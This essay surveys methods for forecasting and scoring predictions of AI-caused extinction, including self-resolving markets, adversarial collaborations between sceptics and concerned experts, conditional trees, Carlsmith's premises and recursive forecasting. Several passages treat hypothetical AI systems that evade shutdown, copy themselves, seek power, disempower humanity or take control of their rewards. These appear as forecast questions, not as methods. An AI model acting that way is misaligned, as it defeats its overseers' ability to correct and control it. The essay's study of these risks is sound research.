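Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, make use of the fact that people who forecast later can learn from those who went before. Forecasters report a probability one at a time. After each report the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody can be sure who will be last. The organiser then pays all but a few of them according to how close they were to the final report. If r is your report and q is the final one, your reward is:

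reward = q × ln(r) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − r)

This method uses the logarithmic scoring rule with the final report in place of the outcome. Suppose you believe the risk is 3%, and you think later forecasters will find evidence that moves the final report to either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. Your expected score is −0.148 if you report 1%, −0.140 if you report 5% and −0.135 if you report 3%, so you do best by reporting what you believe. This works because 3% is the average final report you expect, even though the final report itself will be either 1% or 5%.

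The method therefore works only if the last forecaster is honest and better informed than you, and you have no reason to expect later forecasters to move in a particular direction. If you believe 3% but are sure that a series of sceptics will bring the final report down to 0.1%, your best strategy is to report 0.1%. Lehmann notes that even in theory the best strategy is only approximately honest, and only if everyone else is honest.

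Others have proposed self-resolving markets, in which people trade a contract that pays its own closing price. Lehmann describes this as a bubble without fundamental value, since the contract is worth whatever traders think other traders will pay. In an experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, such markets were as accurate as ordinary ones at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but so many participants failed a comprehension check that they may not have understood how the two kinds of market differed. Slamka and colleagues found self-resolving markets slightly worse than ordinary ones, but their study had only 78 participants, and its forecasts on yes-or-no questions were no better than chance.

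Astral Codex Ten discusses a chain of markets instead. Traders in a market that closes in five years would bet on the price of the next one, and so on until the last market pays out on the real result in 2100. Traders wouldn't have to wait 74 years, but the chain wouldn't work for extinction. The price in the last market should be close to zero, as in any market on extinction, and traders in each earlier market would foresee that and pay close to zero too. A market that closes at random avoids this problem because it never depends on the real result.

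Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak. He doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. One reason is that designers have made the mathematics stronger by making the rules more complicated, and a reward can't influence people who don't understand it. Lehmann also points out that, since scoring against outcomes isn't available, these methods only need to do better than asking people for their opinion and paying them a flat fee.

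An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee is encouraging by that standard. People guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the real one, and could do an unpaid task to draw a marble from the real box as a clue. Those whose pay depended on other people's choices did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, though fewer than people paid for guessing the right box. The researchers explained the payments in full, so the reward must have motivated the extra work. But the clue was certain to be useful, whereas an AI researcher can't know whether another month of reading will help.

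### The best predictors of other people in the XPT

The XPT's rewards for predicting other people's forecasts resemble "shadowing" in Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal. Shadowing pairs each question that won't resolve for years with one that resolves almost immediately. A pessimist can then report a personal estimate of 10% and predict 1% for everyone else, without giving up money to be honest. But the organisers have to hope that the effort people put into the prediction carries over to the personal estimate.

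Intersubjective accuracy is how well a person predicts other people's forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources.

One interpretation is that these people are better judges. Predicting what others will say requires understanding their arguments and setting aside your own view, and both habits probably help with forecasting in general. Results on ordinary questions offer some support for this. Wang and colleagues, whose work Lehmann also reviews, ranked forecasters in old tournaments by comparing their answers with other people's. Keeping only the top tenth slightly improved the combined forecast in many of the datasets, including the Good Judgment Project's. If the same skill extends to forecasting extinction, the lower estimates deserve more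 weight.

The other interpretation is that the score rewards people for holding the majority view. People often assume that others think as they do. Imagine three forecasters who all make that assumption, in a group whose median is 1%:

| Own estimate, and prediction of the median | Error if the group's median is 1% | Error if the group's median is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 points | 19.9 points |
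| 1% | 0 points | 19 points |
| 20% | 19 points | 0 points |

The least worried forecasters seem to understand other people best when the group's median is 1%, and the most worried one does when it is 20%, though none of them knows anything extra about AI or about other people. High estimates also have a built-in disadvantage when the median is low, because a guess below a median of 1% can miss by at most one percentage point, while a guess above it can miss by 99.

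The people most worried about AI overestimated how concerned others were, which fits both interpretations. Poor judges would make that mistake, but so would anyone who assumed that others shared their unusual opinion.

Accuracy on resolved questions could help decide between these interpretations. If intersubjective accuracy is a sign of good judgement, and people who have it are less worried, the most accurate forecasters should also be less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no such pattern on the first 38 questions. This is only weak evidence against the first interpretation. Suppose intersubjective accuracy had a correlation of 0.5 with real accuracy and 0.3 with lower risk estimates. If nothing else connected real accuracy and lower estimates, the correlation between them would be only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which would usually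 go undetected in a tournament with 169 people.

A fairer test would compare people who gave similar estimates of the risk. Among people who all said 3%, nobody is closer to the majority than anyone else, so closeness can't explain why some predicted others' answers better. If the better predictors were also more accurate on the resolved questions, intersubjective accuracy would look like a real skill. If they still gave lower estimates for risks they hadn't been matched on, such as engineered pandemics, those estimates would then deserve more weight.

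Karger and colleagues set a similar standard in 2022. They call such scores imperfect proxies that should be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias in people's estimates or predict real outcomes. The XPT's finding hasn't met that standard for extinction. Until it does, the second interpretation seems safer, because it requires only that most participants thought the risk was low and that people tend to assume others agree with them.

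## Can questions that resolve sooner stand in for the one that may never resolve?

Organisers can't score a forecast of extinction, but they can ask about an earlier event that bears on it. If AI systems can, by 2030, evade attempts to shut them down, many people will worry more about a catastrophe this century, and if they still can't, some will worry less. Researchers call a question a crux when its answer would change someone's estimate. To be useful, a crux also needs an uncertain answer, because people's estimates already account for news they expect.

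### How the same news moves two people

Suppose a believer puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. A test in 2030 will show whether AI systems can evade shutdown. Both people think the test has a 60% chance of finding this ability if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the estimates they should hold afterwards:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if a catastrophe is coming / chance of the result if it isn't)

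The believer starts with odds of 1 to 4 and the sceptic with odds of 1 to 999. If the test finds the ability, both multiply their odds by 60/20, or 3. If it doesn't, both multiply their odds by 40/80, or a half.

| | Believer | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |
| AI can evade shutdown | 42.9% | 0.3% | 42.6 points |
| AI can't evade shutdown | 11.1% | 0.05% | 11.1 points |

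In percentage points, the good news brings them closer and the bad news moves them further apart. The believer's odds remain about 250 times the sceptic's in every row, because both people multiply their odds by the same number. Bad news would narrow the percentage-point gap only if the result were about 4,000 times as likely with a catastrophe coming as without one, which would take the believer to 99.9% and the sceptic to 80%.

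An early question can settle much more of a disagreement when two people disagree only about its answer. Suppose both think the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI can evade shutdown by 2030 and zero if it can't. One gives AI a 50% chance of having that ability by then, which makes the overall risk 20%, while the other gives it a 0.25% chance, which makes the risk 0.1%. Once the question resolved, they would agree that the risk was either 40% or zero, depending on the result.

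### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a search for such questions through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

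The final question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the political reaction to new AI systems such as GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

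Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, through an online forum and about 35 moderated video calls. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for about an hour's work each. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, since the two estimates of catastrophe, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the person's current estimate.

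The question that promised to reduce disagreement most was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The organisers calculated its effect on all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Here are the estimates of the middle pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

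| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. The organisers combined these into 22%, using the geometric mean of odds. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5. They found a 5.35% reduction in disagreement on a logarithmic scale and seem to have applied that percentage to the 22.7 points. On either calculation, the best question would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

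Even that small narrowing depends on whose forecast of the METR question is right. The expected gap falls to 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right but stays at 22.7 if Yael's 31.5% is, because nobody can expect news to move their own estimate in a particular direction.

A very low estimate also limits how likely any early question is to raise it much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will put it at 1% or higher in 2030. The median sceptic said that a yes on the METR question would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. The organisers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so the combined effect could be larger. But the questions overlap, so adding up their separate effects would count some of the same evidence twice.

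Trust was another obstacle. Sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe, but the median sceptic said this would make no difference to them. The second question would therefore probably widen the disagreement, since the concerned participants would become more worried if the researchers did not halve their estimates, while the sceptics' views would not change.

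### A thousand years instead of a century

The groups were closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians, which needn't add up:

| When a disaster of this kind happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
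|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time by 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought many important tasks might still need people and that AI would probably take longer to master physical work.

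Timing explains only part of the closer agreement. The concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the wider range of disasters by the same date was less than five times theirs. Much of the narrowing therefore came from counting milder disasters. If the remaining disagreement is about what happens after 2100, no question that resolves by 2030 is likely to settle it.

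### When the questions resolve

Some of the questions can resolve before 2030 if the event happens early. One asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would decide whether the key ideas came from AI.

The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and the median concerned participant gave it only 10%, but neither group expected the result to make much difference to the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' median estimates were 0.12% and 0.10%.

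Other questions need more time. One is about a forecasting contest between AI and superforecasters in 2030. The METR question also runs until the end of 2030 unless evaluators report all three abilities sooner. A few may never resolve cleanly. For example, judges could argue for a long time over what counts as "a significant concrete example of power-seeking behavior".

### Scoring questions by how much they tell us

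McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for informative questions more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named earlier events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. These events formed a tree whose branches showed how the estimate would change. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters judged how informative they were.

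The score for each question is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect its answer to remove. If p is their probability of extinction, their uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 50%. If c is the probability of a yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the person's estimates of extinction after a yes and a no, then:

score = [H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

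A question whose answer settled whether extinction would happen would score 100%. The imaginary shutdown test would score about 12% for the believer, who puts the probability of extinction at 20%, and 5% for the sceptic, who puts it at 0.1%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions, drawn from interviews, with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. The superforecasters' average score was highest, at 6.3%, for the question of whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The second-highest score, 3.6%, was for a question about AI systems taking away people's rights by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voters out of a national election. The best question from the forecasting websites scored only 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as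 those from the websites.

Popular questions are an easy standard to beat, since nobody chose them for what they reveal about extinction. The study gives stronger evidence that interviews can improve the questions than that the improved questions are good enough. Even the top question leaves almost 94% of the uncertainty unresolved, and it would resolve yes only after many people had died. The scores come from eight forecasters, most or all of them sceptical, who had to judge some questions in a minute or less.

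A more basic problem is that people may not react to news as they predict. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates when politicians began to pay attention to AI. In ten-minute forecasts, the same group gave a median 37% chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused a pair of growing disasters. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, their median was 17%, below their starting estimate.

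Organisers can check whether people update as they predicted by asking them again after each question resolves. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series, anyone can now forecast extinction from AI together with four of the study's most informative questions. Updating as predicted would not show that the updates were right.

### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's account of how events might unfold and filling in one's own probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a well-known account of this kind in 2021, with six premises about what would happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

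1. People can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and have advanced skills, at an affordable cost (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use (40%).
4. Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. They permanently disempower almost all of humanity (40%).
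6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Superforecasters who reviewed the argument premise by premise gave a much lower estimate. With this method, readers can see which premises the two sides disagree about, which they couldn't do from two overall percentages alone.

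The product is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Six steps at 80% give 26%, but six at 60% give 5%. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious about every step can therefore get a product that is far too low. If each of six steps really has a 99% chance, the product is 94%, but a forecaster who never goes above 95% will get at most 74%.

The product also understates the total risk if there are other routes to catastrophe, because it covers only the one described. If Carlsmith's route has a 5% chance and an independent one, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus, has a 3% chance, the chance of catastrophe by at least one of them is about 8%.

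The steps can also depend on one another. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out careless or careful about AI, and each of six steps has a 90% chance in the careless world and a 30% chance in the careful one. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the six 60%s gives about 5%. The true probability that all six happen is about 27%, nearly all of it from the careless world, where the chance is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by asking how likely each step is given that all the earlier ones have happened, but few people find that easy to imagine. Ignoring dependence can also make the product too high, for example if early disasters make governments more careful and later steps less likely.

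People can use the same arithmetic to argue for opposite conclusions. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said extinction was unlikely because many things would all have to go wrong, and some of the concerned participants replied that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival needs six steps with an 80% chance each, the risk of catastrophe is 74%. As with support theory, the answer depends partly on which outcome people break into parts.

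Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left this reply out of their account of the concerned group's case. Other readers argued over whether to trust long chains of reasoning. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory. Another answered that such arguments are usually wrong about the future, and that they should be trusted less when they fail to persuade forecasters with good records. That is a fair reason for caution, though the superforecasters themselves forecast AI progress poorly in the XPT.

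### Narrower questions about cyberattacks

Recent models of AI-assisted cyberattacks decompose the risk into quantities that experts know more about. For one type of attacker and target, the modellers multiply together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They break a successful attack into steps such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security tasks up to a given difficulty.

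The modellers argue that narrow questions are easier to answer well. Experts in their workshops said such questions were easier to reason about, and they agreed with each other more readily. If asked directly for the total damage, each expert might have a different attack in mind. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, so a company can see which step to defend. A 1975 study of American reactors gave nuclear engineers a similar benefit. Its probabilities were contested, but it identified apparently minor faults as a major source of danger four years before such faults led to the Three Mile Island accident.

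Critics reply that agreement on the parts can hide disagreement about how they fit together. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and defenders will spend more on stopping them. A model that treats its quantities as independent and defences as fixed leaves out both effects, while an expert asked for the total might allow for them. The modellers acknowledge these simplifications and say they haven't yet tested their models against real incidents.

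It would help to ask experts to estimate both the parts and the total. A large difference between an expert's total and the one calculated from the parts would show that the model was incomplete or the expert had missed something. For cyberattacks, records of actual damage could eventually show which total was closer. Nobody has such records for the last steps of Carlsmith's argument, and the modellers plan a more qualitative approach to the loss of human control over AI.

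### Scoring each forecast against the next

Even a good early question may take years to resolve. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes a way to reward forecasters sooner. The proposal is for AI systems that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering, but the same reasoning applies to people who don't want to wait.

Arun's example is an election in November. In August, the forecaster predicts their own September forecast, in September they predict their October forecast, and in October they predict the election result. The organiser scores each of the first two forecasts against the next one as soon as it is made, and scores the October forecast against the result. A forecaster who expects the last forecast to be honest should make the one before it honest too, and so on back to August.

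The chain depends on the last comparison. Without it, Arun notes, forecasters could score well with arbitrary answers as long as later forecasts agreed with them. If everyone said 5% every year, every forecast would get a perfect score, whether the risk was 0.1% or 50%.

Small biases can also build up along the chain. Suppose forecasters make one forecast a year from 2026 to 2099, and each deliberately reports 0.1 percentage points less than they expect the next forecast to be. After 74 such steps, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% will report 2.6%. Arun expects repeated training to correct biases like this in AI systems, because every forecast that misses the next one loses reward. But with a maximum reward of £1,000 and a score based on squared error, missing by 0.1 percentage points costs only a tenth of a penny. Lack of knowledge is less of a problem, because it needn't add a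 new error at every step.

A chain that ends with human extinction fails, as the chain of prediction markets does, because the last forecaster does best by reporting zero, and so does everyone before them. Arun raises a similar problem with AI takeover, since the AI systems that took over might control the rewards. The proposal is therefore to use chains for events that resolve well before a takeover could happen, such as the first failures of the safeguards meant to prevent one.
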